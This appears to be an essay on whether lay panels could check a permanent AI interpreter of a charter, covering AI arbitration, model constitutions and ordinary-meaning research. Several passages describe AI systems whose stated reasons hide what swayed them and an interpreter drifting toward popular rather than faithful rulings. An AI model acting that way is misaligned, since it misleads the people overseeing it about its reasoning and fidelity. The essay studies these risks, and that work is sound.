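# Lay Juries and Mixed Tribunals as Checks on Machine Legal Rulings

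## Machine rulings under a founding charter, and the lay bodies that might check them

A founding charter, such as a national constitution, sets up an institution and limits what it may do. When disputes come up that the drafters did not foresee, somebody has to rule on what the words require. In most countries judges do this until they retire or die, and their successors sometimes read the same words differently. Suppose a state, a company or a league of states permanently gave the job to an AI system instead. This system, the interpreter, would apply one text to a very large number of cases for a very long time. People living under its rulings would want some way of finding out whether it still followed the charter.

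Legal systems have long used people without legal training to check official power. Here, a lay reviewer is such a person who judges one of the interpreter's rulings. The worry is that lay reviewers could report only that they dislike a ruling. That bears on the ruling's acceptability (whether people are willing to live under it) but does not settle its fidelity (whether it is a correct or defensible reading of the charter).

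### The stored judge

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022, gave an early and detailed account of how a permanent interpreter could work. Their subject is wider than law. They ask whether artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would let somebody fix an institution's goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They think it would, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to try. A much shorter term would raise the same problem of review, since an interpreter that sat for eighty years would outlast nearly everyone who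 helped write its charter.

Copies in many places, together with digital error correction, can protect a document or a whole AI system against decay. It is harder to work out what "preserving democracy" requires in a new dispute, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest also storing a judge that can interpret the rules. This judge could be an AI system or possibly a group of emulated human minds. When an unclear case arises, the institution starts the judge afresh from the stored copy and puts the case to it. The judge has no memory of earlier cases, so it cannot have drifted while deciding them.

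It still has to learn about the case in front of it, and here the scheme gets less tidy. If the world has changed a great deal, the judge needs a long briefing, and whoever chooses what goes into the briefing may change the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues ask outright when such a change counts as drift and when it is a proper response to new information. They give three grounds for suspecting drift:

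- The new ruling contradicts the original values, and those values were so clear that any sensible listener would recognise the contradiction.
- A copy of the judge that knows less about the case hears a fair summary and is confident that the better-informed copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The ruling depends on something that ought not to matter, such as the order in which the judge met the arguments. To catch this, the institution would start many copies, brief each one differently and let them compare their views.

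The less-informed copy is in much the same position as a lay reviewer, who may know the charter fairly well but very little about the case. Finnveden and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is usually easy to make a good decision sound terrible unless the summary includes every crucial piece of information. They conclude that the scheme needs either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar before the less-informed copy may declare the other one wrong. Twelve citizens reading a two-page digest of a ruling would face the same problem, probably in a worse form, because the copies at least share the judge's background knowledge.

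In this scheme, other AI systems do nearly all the checking, and many of them are copies of the judge. Copies are good at detecting changes, but if the original misread the charter from the start, every faithful copy would misread it in the same way, and their agreement would not show that the reading was correct. This is a reason to include some reviewers, such as citizens, who did not come out of the same training process.

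### What machines decide today

No state lets a machine rule on its constitution. The most advanced use of AI as a decision-maker seems to be in arbitration, where the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private third party's ruling. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution to generate awards (arbitrators' rulings), and reported that the association had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

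The association's rules for the service took effect on 18 February 2026, and Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) describes the procedure. Both sides must opt in. They exchange written submissions in cycles of ten business days, with no hearing. The AI summarises the claims, the evidence and the legal authorities, and the parties may correct its summaries. It then produces a preliminary decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues as the award. The AI also selects this arbitrator from the association's roster, which is an odd way to appoint someone meant to check its work.

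Few people used the service in its first months. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, noted that the tool had issued no award as of March 2026, in part because both parties must consent. The association claims that the tool cuts costs by 35–45% compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration, but that figure was not based on completed cases.

Some lawmakers and judges want to keep machines out of the decision. California's Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, starting on 1 January 2027. Quebec's Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had delegated authority in this way. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports both. It is not obvious from the statute's wording whether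 a human who edits and signs a machine's draft has delegated part of the decision, and the association's service depends on the answer wherever the statute applies.

Courts do little to check whether an arbitrator, human or machine, got the law right. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court may overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, misbehaved or showed bias. In *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the law professor David Horton says that courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that one invented citation would be enough to undo an award. So an award can stand even if the arbitrator misread the contract. Parties accept this because they chose arbitration when they could have gone to court, a choice that people living under a permanent interpreter would not have.

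Public courts mostly use AI as an aid. According to Buckland (2025), in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, the guidance issued to judges in England and Wales in December 2023 describes AI as useful for summaries and administrative work but risky for legal research and analysis. Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?* reports that Israel's Director of the Courts has issued an ethics code ahead of a planned system for judges that runs on Google's Gemini model. In the United States, the Senate Judiciary Committee rebuked two federal judges who issued, then withdrew, inaccurate orders that their staff had drafted with AI, according to Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI*.

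Buckland, a former British justice secretary, wants to go much further. The backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, has passed 70,000 cases, up from about 45,000 before the pandemic. He expects people to become increasingly willing to consent to automated decisions. The American arbitration service's slow start suggests otherwise, though a few months of one narrow scheme is not much evidence.

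Constitutional questions are harder for a machine to settle than construction claims, though reading the documents is no longer the difficulty. *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) notes that until about 2022 AI systems could not respond sensibly to most written inputs, whereas current models can analyse long and complex legal documents. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes a small trial in which ChatGPT and Claude were asked to decide two US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action in college admissions. Some runs left the method open, while others told the model to follow a particular school, such as originalism, which looks to a text's meaning when it was adopted. The article concludes that AI cannot remove the need for moral and political judgment in reading a constitution. Two cases and two chatbots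 are thin evidence, but the conclusion rests more on the nature of the task than on the models. If it is right, a better interpreter would still be choosing between readings, and reviewers would have to decide which of its choices the charter allows.

### Charters that machines already interpret

AI developers now write founding documents for their own models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents describe how a model should behave, and the model must interpret them whenever a request falls outside the clear cases. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should be "broadly safe" and "broadly ethical", among other things, and Claude itself must work out most of what these broad phrases require.

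These documents differ from national charters in who wrote them and who enforces them. As Lawfare has pointed out, they were not produced by a democratic process, apart from a few experiments with public input, and nobody outside the company settles disputes over what they mean. Another Lawfare article proposes a court inside the company. Users could submit claims that a rule is unclear, and the model could flag cases in which it was unsure how to apply its own rules. AI would then sort the claims by whether the text already gives a clear answer, whether two principles conflict, and whether a ruling would matter to many users. A few novel cases would go to an "internal supreme court". Such sorting is probably unavoidable at these volumes, but it means that a version of the model helps decide which disputes about its own charter anyone else hears.

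Outside review of a technology company's rules has one well-known precedent, the Oversight Board that Meta, then called Facebook, announced plans for in 2018. People soon nicknamed it the Supreme Court of Facebook, and it took its first cases in 2020. According to Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026), the board still exists but matters much less since Meta all but gave up moderating content, which left it with little to review.

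### Four kinds of lay body

Lay people already judge or advise in several kinds of public body. Four of these are plausible models for reviewing an interpreter, and they differ in ways that affect how well they would do it.

| Body | Who picks the members | What they see | What question they answer | What their answer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | A court, mostly by random draw | Evidence in open court and the judge's instructions on the law | Has one side proved its case? | Decides the case, often without reasons |
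| Mixed court | Local authorities, parties or courts, often for a term of years | The same trial as the professional judges beside them | Is the defendant guilty, and what is the sentence? | Counts as votes in a joint decision |
| Review board | Usually a mayor, council or other public authority | The file on a complaint, after the event | Did an official break the rules? | Often only recommends |
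| Citizens' assembly | Organisers, by lot | Briefings from experts and advocates | What should the law or policy be? | Recommends to a government, a legislature or the voters |

The **jury** is the most independent of these inside a courtroom, because jurors deliberate without the judge. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) reviews how the random selection of jurors falls short in practice. American courts often work from voter lists that leave out unregistered citizens, and lawyers may strike some candidates without giving a reason. In England and the United States the jury returns a general verdict, such as "not guilty", without explanation. Spain requires written reasons, and Russia has jurors answer detailed questions, which amounts to a special verdict. Jurors normally take the law from the judge, although early English juries decided legal issues as well as facts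 until trained judges claimed the law for themselves (Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues, *Juries, Lay Judges, and Mixed Courts*). A modern jury therefore has little practice in deciding whether a judge has read the law correctly, which a charter review would require. An American jury's verdict also sets no precedent, whereas an interpreter's ruling presumably would.

In a **mixed court**, lay and professional judges deliberate and vote together. The lay judges, also called lay assessors, serve for a fixed term in Germany and Croatia and for a single trial in Japan. Selection is often political. Hans and colleagues report that parties propose the candidates in Germany, although communities are supposed to draw up the lists. Japan seats six lay people with three professionals and requires at least one professional in any majority. The Argentine province of Córdoba seats eight with three,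 so the lay members could outvote the judges, but they almost never do. A mixed court can give reasons because a professional can write the opinion. Readers can then more easily check whether the court relied on the text, although it is harder to tell whose reading the opinion records.

A **review board** examines complaints against officials, most familiarly the police. Its members usually check whether a decision someone else has made followed the rules, which is closer to auditing an interpreter than anything a jury does. The rules tend to be concrete, such as a police department's policy on the use of force. A board can often only make recommendations, and the officials it reviews, or their superiors, then decide what happens.

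A **citizens' assembly** recommends policy. Organisers select its members by lot (sortition), usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members hear evidence and discuss it, often across several weekends, before making a recommendation. An assembly usually has more time to learn than a jury. But it normally considers what people should want, so its members learn to judge what is acceptable. Deciding whether a ruling followed a charter would be a different task.

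### How common lay judgment is

Lay people decide at least some criminal cases in close to two-thirds of the world's countries, according to the global survey that Hans and colleagues cite, and a substantial number of countries use them in civil disputes. That count includes forms beyond juries and mixed courts, but not review boards or citizens' assemblies. In England and Wales, lay magistrates, who are trained volunteers, and professional district judges together handle about 98% of criminal cases. In Rwanda, community courts called gacaca, with some 250,000 lay judges, tried about 1.9 million cases arising from the 1994 genocide before they closed in 2012. The government removed roughly 35% of those judges for ineffectiveness, corruption or involvement in the genocide.

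The recent growth in lay participation has come mostly in countries that had relied on professional judges. South Korea introduced juries in 2008 and Japan its mixed courts in 2009. By 2024, 11 of Argentina's 23 provinces had passed laws for criminal jury trials. In the newer systems that Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues describe, public mistrust of judges drove the change, because of corruption in some places and wrongful convictions in others. Similar mistrust would easily extend to a machine interpreter. These reforms are evidence that lay participation meets a demand for trust, which it may do whether or not the lay members catch legal errors.

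Other countries have reduced their use of juries. Norway replaced its juries with mixed courts, and its last jury delivered a verdict in 2019. The causes Hans and colleagues list for this decline include unpopular verdicts, an elite preference for professionals, and unease about verdicts that come without reasons. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights did not require juries to give reasons, but it held that the defendant and the public must be able to understand the verdict.

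The two-thirds figure also does not measure how often lay people decide cases or what effect their decisions have. In South Korea, the jury only advises the judge. In the United States, the country many people associate most closely with the jury, plea bargaining now resolves almost all criminal charges before a jury hears them.

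## Faithful and acceptable: two different verdicts on a ruling

Before jurors, lay assessors, board members or assembly members could give a verdict on an interpreter's ruling, somebody would have to settle what question the verdict answers. "Is it fair?" would be a poor question. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* breaks a judge's fairness into several parts, including accuracy (finding the right rules and facts) and fidelity, some of which conflict. A panel might call a ruling fair because it liked the result, and the public might take this to mean that the interpreter had followed the charter.

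### How faithful is faithful?

A hypothetical charter has one clause on surveillance: "No public authority may search a person's private messages without a warrant that names that person and the offence." An interpreter could be faithful to this clause in a stronger or a weaker sense.

The strongest claim about a ruling is that it gives the correct reading. This assumes that a correct reading exists even in hard cases, as the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Dworkin held that a new decision must fit earlier ones and that judges should decide in line with their community's sense of political fairness. If he was right, fidelity and acceptability overlap, because a reading's correctness depends partly on what people think is fair. A panel's dislike of one ruling would still matter little, since a community's sense of fairness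 is broader and slower to change than its reaction to a case in the news.

A more modest claim is that the ruling falls within the range of defensible readings. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the core of a rule, where its words plainly apply, from a penumbra, where competent readers can disagree. A police officer who opens a suspect's inbox has plainly searched her messages. It is less clear that he has done so if he only asks the phone company for a list of the people she wrote to. Either answer would be defensible, at least until the interpreter picks one. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal to verify legal reasoning by computer, treats this as how case law ordinarily works, with each decision in the penumbra shrinking it and enlarging the core. If the interpreter were permanent, its own rulings would determine how wide the range of defensible readings remained.

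Constitutional disputes probably fall in the penumbra more often than most. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four language models predict every case argued in the US Supreme Court's October 2025 term. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's usual ideological alignment, not from analysis of the particular case. If ideology predicts votes that well, either the legal texts leave the justices a good deal of room or the justices often depart from them, and a reviewer would find it hard to tell which.

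The weakest claim is that a ruling is consistent with the interpreter's earlier rulings and stated reasons. This claim is attractive because reviewers can check it without forming their own view of the charter. But an interpreter that misread the clause in its first case and kept repeating the misreading would pass every time, while a ruling that corrected the mistake would fail. *Closing the Loop* concedes that its own scheme has much the same flaw, since the checker will faithfully verify a wrong conclusion if somebody encodes the wrong rule in the program.

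A ruling's stated reasons are also an unreliable standard to check it against. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models graded pairs of answers to which researchers had attached irrelevant labels. The models consistently favoured answers labelled 2025 over answers labelled 1950, but their explanations never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found much the same across more models, though they occasionally acknowledged the labels on factual questions. Grading answers is very different from deciding cases, and some of these models are now old. Still, a reviewer who compares a ruling with its stated reasons may be checking it against a justification that had little to do with how the interpreter reached it.

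A panel that sees only outcomes learns even less. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) reports a comparison of machine-written formal versions of ten EU legal provisions, which used software to find the cases where the versions disagreed. A version that misstates the law can still reach the right result in some cases, so one correct result is only weak evidence that the whole version is right. The method suggests that reviewers who want to find out which reading an interpreter holds should look at cases where rival readings give different answers.

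### Accepting a result and accepting the institution

People may find a ruling acceptable because they like the result, or because they think the institution had the right to decide, whatever they think of the result. Political scientists often call the first specific support and the second diffuse support.

Judges themselves distinguish a faithful ruling from an acceptable one. In a published conversation (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), Cynthia Norton, chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, says that if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She accepts the system that requires the ruling, but she might add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider.

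So "Is this acceptable?" is ambiguous unless the panel knows which sense to use. Members who think about results will object to every ruling they dislike, while those who think about the institution may let a bad ruling through because they trust the interpreter in general. That trust may rest on little more than a run of results they liked. In the next example, the panel that is asked about acceptability judges results.

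### Four rulings on one clause

Suppose the interpreter rules on the surveillance clause four times.

- After a night of rioting, the police ask to search the messages of everyone in the district. The interpreter refuses, because no warrant names them. Most residents approve.
- A kidnapper sends demands from an anonymous account. The police have a warrant for the account but cannot name its owner. The interpreter forbids the search, and the public is furious.
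- Fraudsters are robbing pensioners, and the government wants to scan everybody's messages for signs of fraud without warrants. The interpreter allows it because the need is grave. Fraud falls, and people are delighted.
- The tax office wants to search the messages of anyone who files late, again without warrants. The interpreter allows it, and people hate it.

The clause makes an exception only for a warrant that names the person, not for grave need. No defensible reading therefore supports the fraud and tax rulings. The kidnapping ruling is at least defensible, though someone could argue that a warrant identifying the account is enough to name the person.

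| Ruling | "Is this acceptable?" | "Is this what the clause says?" |
|---|---|---|
| Riot: search refused | Yes | Yes |
| Kidnapping: search refused | No | Yes |
| Fraud: scan allowed | Yes | No |
| Tax: search allowed | No | No |

The right-hand column assumes a competent panel. That panel would disagree with the other panel about the kidnapping and fraud rulings, with very different consequences. The kidnapping ruling would bring protests and demands for a review, and competent reviewers would find that the interpreter had followed the clause. The process would take time and lose goodwill, but people who still objected could try to amend the charter. Almost nobody would complain about the fraud ruling, so a review board that waits for complaints would never examine it. A panel asked about acceptability would approve the ruling if it saw it.

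The fraud ruling then becomes a precedent. When the tax office also wants to search without a warrant, the interpreter can reason that grave need has already justified one such search and that lost revenue is a grave need too. A ruling for the tax office is now consistent with the interpreter's earlier rulings and stated reasons. In Hart's terms, the core of the rule now includes an exception that its drafters never wrote. Citizens who want to fight the tax ruling must attack the fraud ruling they cheered, and by then the government may have been scanning messages for years.

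An interpreter could come to favour acceptable rulings over faithful ones without scheming to do so. Models seem to be fairly good at anticipating what people will think. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites several papers in which models accurately simulated human answers to legal tasks, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) extends the comparison to twenty-six models and twenty-five judgments of what counts as "reasonable" behaviour in law. If developers trained an interpreter partly on public approval, or replaced it whenever it became unpopular, they would select for rulings that please people, faithful or not.

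### Do models follow the rules more strictly than judges?

How often an interpreter would issue rulings like the one on the kidnapping depends on how strictly it applies rules when the result is unattractive. Researchers have tested how strict models are by giving them cases already given to human judges.

In the original experiment, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, and each judge saw one of the four combinations. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between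 the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

The sample was only 31 judges, or about eight for each combination, so a modest effect of precedent could have gone unnoticed. But Spamann and colleagues put a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent (*Judges in the Lab*, 2021). By contrast, 91 students from elite US law schools who were given the original appeal followed the precedent and were not swayed by sympathy (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024).

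In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its decisions, like the students', were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. Tech.co's *Study*, a news report on the experiment, says that GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases, against 85% for the students. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had Claude draft and lightly edited, Posner and Saran (2025) describe trying to make the model act more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it outright to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always treated them as legally irrelevant.

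A later experiment used a dull but tricky question, which state's law should govern a lawsuit. The human results come from Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, who gave 61 federal judges fifty minutes to decide a car-accident case. Some judges had to apply a rule, which fixes the answer fairly precisely, and others a standard, which leaves more to judgment. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no sign that sympathy did. Posner compared judges and models on this kind of question in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and made no mistakes.

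So in both experiments the models followed the law more strictly than the judges did. It is harder to say how far this carries over to a charter. In both, the researchers could score rulings against something definite, such as a precedent or the governing state's law. A charter that forbids "unreasonable" searches offers no such definite standard. Models can also be swayed by some kinds of sympathy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models were less impressed than people by prestige, but even more inclined to think well of someone for having been a victim.

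Posner and Saran, as quoted by Norton and Rapoport, consider it a strength that judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes, and they conclude that GPT must be the worse judge because it decided like a student. That inference looks weak, because professionals may be better than students at running trials and weighing witnesses, and so better judges overall, yet still be worse at following precedent. Posner and Saran may well be right that a good judge sometimes bends a rule. But a test of fidelity is meant to catch such departures, and in the war-crimes experiment a reviewer could not have detected them from the judges' written reasons.

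A permanent interpreter as strict as GPT-4o would probably make many rulings like the one on the kidnapping, and a panel asked whether they were acceptable would reject them. If the institution treated each rejection as proof of error and retrained the interpreter, the interpreter would learn to bend the clause for sympathetic cases. Posner and Saran tried only prompts, which failed, but retraining might well work.

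### The case that lay people can judge only acceptability

The sceptic's argument has four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. *What a charter requires is a question for legal experts.* This fails, at least in part, if drafters address a charter to the people who live under it and its words mean what those people would take them to mean. Some judges and scholars already propose to use language models as evidence of ordinary meaning, an idea that Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject. The evidence that matters here concerns ordinary readers and the status of their understanding in law.

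2. *Lay people lack the expertise to catch a misreading.* *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives this some support. Researchers put GPT-4.1 and other models through the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the examiners found serious faults in the legal analysis. Yet the best answers could look professionally drafted to non-experts, and one examiner said that such work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes and hide them better. The historical tests are the American juries that once decided questions of law, and the Athenian courts in which ordinary citizens judged whether a proposal broke existing law. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, report that lay people mostly behave very differently from judges in legal tasks. This does not make the lay people worse.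 In a 2023 version of the same review, Holste and Spamann call the measured effect of law on judges' own decisions "puzzlingly weak."

3. *Asked what a text requires, lay people report what they want.* Experiments on lay judgement of rulings test this directly, and some compare the public with judges, as *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* does with 253 judges and a sample of 800 members of the public. Jury nullification is evidence too. Jurors who understand a law and refuse to apply it have already separated what it requires from what they want, although a general verdict conceals this.

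4. *No change in procedure would help.* Mixed courts, police review boards and citizens' assemblies all test this, because each gives lay people some help that a jury lacks. The Soviet and Chinese mixed courts also show whether lay members judge for themselves or merely defer to the professionals. Methods of selection matter as well, since a panel drawn from one faction may share its wishes.

The conclusion depends on the claim about lay people's wishes as well as the claims about their expertise. If lay people only lacked legal knowledge, their answers about whether a ruling is faithful would be noisy, but many independent answers would still be informative if each were right somewhat more often than chance. How informative would depend on the panels' error rates. If their answers follow their wishes, adding more people only measures the ruling's popularity more precisely, and a large panel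 could confidently approve the fraud ruling.

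## Ordinary readers as the audience of a charter

The claim that only legal experts can say what a charter requires is weakest if the drafters wrote it for the people who live under it. A lay panel would then be a small sample of the intended readers, and its answers would be direct evidence of whether a ruling is faithful to the charter. This argument also depends on ordinary readers agreeing with each other and on the charter using words they know.

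### What the text told the public

The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum defends this idea. *The Public Meaning Thesis* (Solum 2022) holds that the original meaning of the US Constitution is roughly what each provision meant to competent speakers of American English when it was framed and ratified. Lawyers call this original public meaning, and it is the main form of originalism today. Much of Solum's evidence is historical. The Constitution begins "We the People". As many as two hundred separate printings had appeared by the end of 1787, and some Connecticut towns debated the document when they chose delegates to the ratifying convention. In 1819 Chief Justice John Marshall argued that the public would probably never understand a constitution as detailed as a legal code.

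Solum distinguishes the ideas that a text conveys to its readers from the legal effect that courts give it, which may go further. When the words don't settle a case, officials have to add to them, which he calls construction. His theory therefore makes ordinary readers authorities on only part of a ruling. In the surveillance example, they can say that a tax office search without a warrant contradicts the clause. But if the words leave open whether a list of the people someone wrote to counts as her "private messages", ordinary readers have no special standing to decide.

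### The people as final authority

Popular constitutionalism is a claim about who has the power to interpret the Constitution. Larry Kramer, a former dean of Stanford Law School, argues in *The People Themselves* that in America "[f]inal interpretive authority rested with the people themselves" (quoted in LegBranch's *Popular constitutionalism*). He wants to restore that authority and objects to judicial supremacy, the idea that the Supreme Court is the Constitution's sole authoritative interpreter. According to First Things' review of the book, also titled *The People Themselves*, Kramer expects the people to act through the elected branches of government. A more hostile review, *Popular? Constitutionalism?*, describes the tradition he admires as one that lets presidents act as tribunes of the people and has at times included interpretation by mob.

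The two theories would treat the popular fraud ruling differently. On Solum's view, scanning everyone's messages without a warrant would violate the clause even if the whole country approved, because today's public can misread the text. On Kramer's view, if the elected branches endorsed the ruling with public support, no higher authority could correct them. His view therefore leaves little practical difference between fidelity and acceptability. It could justify letting a legislature overrule a permanent interpreter, but it gives little support to an unelected panel of twelve. The case for lay panels as judges of fidelity therefore rests mainly on public meaning.

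### Does a text have one ordinary meaning?

Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during oral argument that the most useful way to settle what a law's words mean would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia (2020) ran a similar survey on the word "vehicle", which legal theorists have long debated using an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. He asked 201 lay people, 232 students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 96 American judges whether each of twenty-five things, from a car to a pair of crutches, was a vehicle.

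Tobia randomly split each group into three. Some people answered from their own understanding of the word, some had only a dictionary definition, and the rest had only data on how writers use the word, taken from a large collection of texts called a corpus. In the last two conditions, he replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", so that people had to rely on the definition or the data.

Lay people, students and judges gave very similar answers when they relied on their own understanding. All three groups split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle. Dictionary definitions and corpus data did much worse at matching ordinary judgment, with average error rates mostly between 20% and 35%. Most judges given the dictionary definition counted a baby shoulder-carrier as a vehicle, while about 81% of judges given the corpus data said an aeroplane was not. A further experiment with 2,835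 people and ten words, including "weapon" and "labor", again found large gaps between these tools and ordinary judgment.

This is some evidence against the idea that judges understand ordinary words better than everyone else. But each condition had only about thirty judges, and the question was about a word outside any dispute. Judges and lay people could agree on what a word means and still disagree about how a rule applies to a case.

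The split over the canoe is a bigger problem for lay review. If a population divides 50–50, two panels of eleven people drawn from it will reach opposite majorities half the time, even if nobody has misread anything. Tobia suggests that in such cases there may be no clear fact about ordinary meaning. By contrast, *Best Meaning Interpretation* (2025), a lecture by a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, maintains that law has an objectively best meaning, which judges must find. Both could be right if the best legal meaning sometimes differs from the ordinary one, but ordinary readers would then lose their special authority in those cases.

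Readers often agree on what disputed legal words mean. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martinez gave 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers the disputed words from 180 cases. In each case, a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning by applying one canon (a rule of thumb for reading legal texts) over another that supported the opposite reading. About three-quarters of participants tended to choose the same reading, and the courts had chosen that reading in four out of five cases.

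In the remaining fifth, a court had called its reading plain, but most participants did not share it. A lay panel could have flagged many of those rulings. This is probably the best evidence here that lay readers can detect some departures from a text. A panel of lawyers might have done equally well, although lawyers who spend their careers working under a permanent interpreter might become less willing to contradict it. Broad charter phrases such as "unreasonable searches" would probably produce less agreement than the wording in these cases.

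### Rules and technical terms

People read rules differently from how they classify objects. *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) asked 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students to evaluate hypothetical scenarios, each designed to trigger a particular interpretive canon. It concluded that ordinary people read rules with an "intuitive anti-literalism", which is awkward for judges who equate ordinary meaning with literal meaning.

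The surveillance clause requires a warrant that "names that person". Lay reviewers who don't read rules literally might decide that a warrant identifying the kidnapper's account is close enough, which seems sensible. The same habit could lead them to find an unwritten exception for fraud, and it would be hard to tell from the verdict whether they had read the clause flexibly or simply liked the result.

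Lay readers can miss the technical meaning of legal terms. In *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, McGinnis and Rappaport (2024) argue that "public meaning" at first contrasted what a text expressed with what its authors secretly intended, and that Solum did not use it for lay people's understanding until 2008. In their view, the Constitution is written in "the language of the law", which contains all of ordinary English plus legal terms. For example, the Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". An ordinary dictionary leaves "unusual" vague, but they say that in the legal usage of the time it meant something like "against long-settled practice". If most prisons adopted a new punishment within five years, it might be usual in the everyday sense, so a lay panel would probably approve it even if it failed the legal test.

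McGinnis and Rappaport also think the Constitution had two audiences. Voters needed only a general understanding to choose delegates, while the officials who would enforce it needed precision. Solum replies that drafters can use technical terms and still write for the public, because ordinary people can ask someone who knows. His example is a Massachusetts farmer puzzled by "Letters of Marque and Reprisal" (government licences for private ships to seize enemy vessels), who could ask a lawyer or a sea captain.

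Ordinary people seem to accept that experts know best what some words mean. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023), by Tobia and colleagues, reports experiments in which lay people credited lawyers with expertise about legal meanings and deferred to them on technical terms. The paper concludes that courts should presume a legal meaning. This weakens the case for an unaided lay panel, since many ordinary readers would want advice before answering. The choice of adviser then matters a great deal, because under a permanent interpreter the most convenient adviser would be the interpreter itself, whose rulings the panel is meant to check.

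### Old words and new readers

A charter meant to last for centuries will outlive its first readers. Solum argues in *The Fixation Thesis* (2015) that a provision's linguistic meaning is fixed when it is adopted. One of his examples is the Constitution's promise to protect the states against "domestic violence." The phrase there refers to riots and uprisings within a state, but most readers today would think of abuse in the home. A panel of living readers who relied on their own understanding would misread the clause, and the argument that they are its audience would no longer apply.

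Reviewers could try to reconstruct what the first readers understood, but historians are better suited to this than lay panels. Even historians have weak tools, since they cannot survey those readers. Tobia points out that modern dictionaries and corpora are larger and better than old ones, so if the modern ones fail to match people's understanding today, there is little reason to trust the older ones about the past. The surviving documents are also unrepresentative. Balls & Strikes, an opinion site about the courts, complains that a handful of college graduates wrote a disproportionate share of the texts in founding-era databases. Fallon (2021) questions whether there was a single public meaning to find, and raises the alternative view that the same provision can have meant several things at the time.

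Alternatively, reviewers could apply the words as people understand them now, which would make living readers the right audience again. Solum notes in *The Fixation Thesis* that if contemporary understanding were enough to make a change legitimate, the Supreme Court could make any change it liked, provided it could alter how people used the words. He assumes that defenders of contemporary meaning would not want to accept this.

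A machine interpreter that rules on millions of cases, and whose phrasing every agency copies into its forms and letters, might influence everyday speech much more than a human court does. If it held for twenty years that automated scanning is not a "search", people might well start to use the word that way. A new panel, asked whether the fraud ruling fits the clause, could then honestly answer yes.

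### Language models as evidence of what people mean

Since polling the public on every disputed word is slow, some judges have tried asking a language model. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, started the debate in 2024. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, and the parties disputed whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom joined the court's decision in full but wrote separately to suggest that models might help judges find ordinary meaning. He stressed his caution by writing "might—might—" in the passage reprinted in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024).

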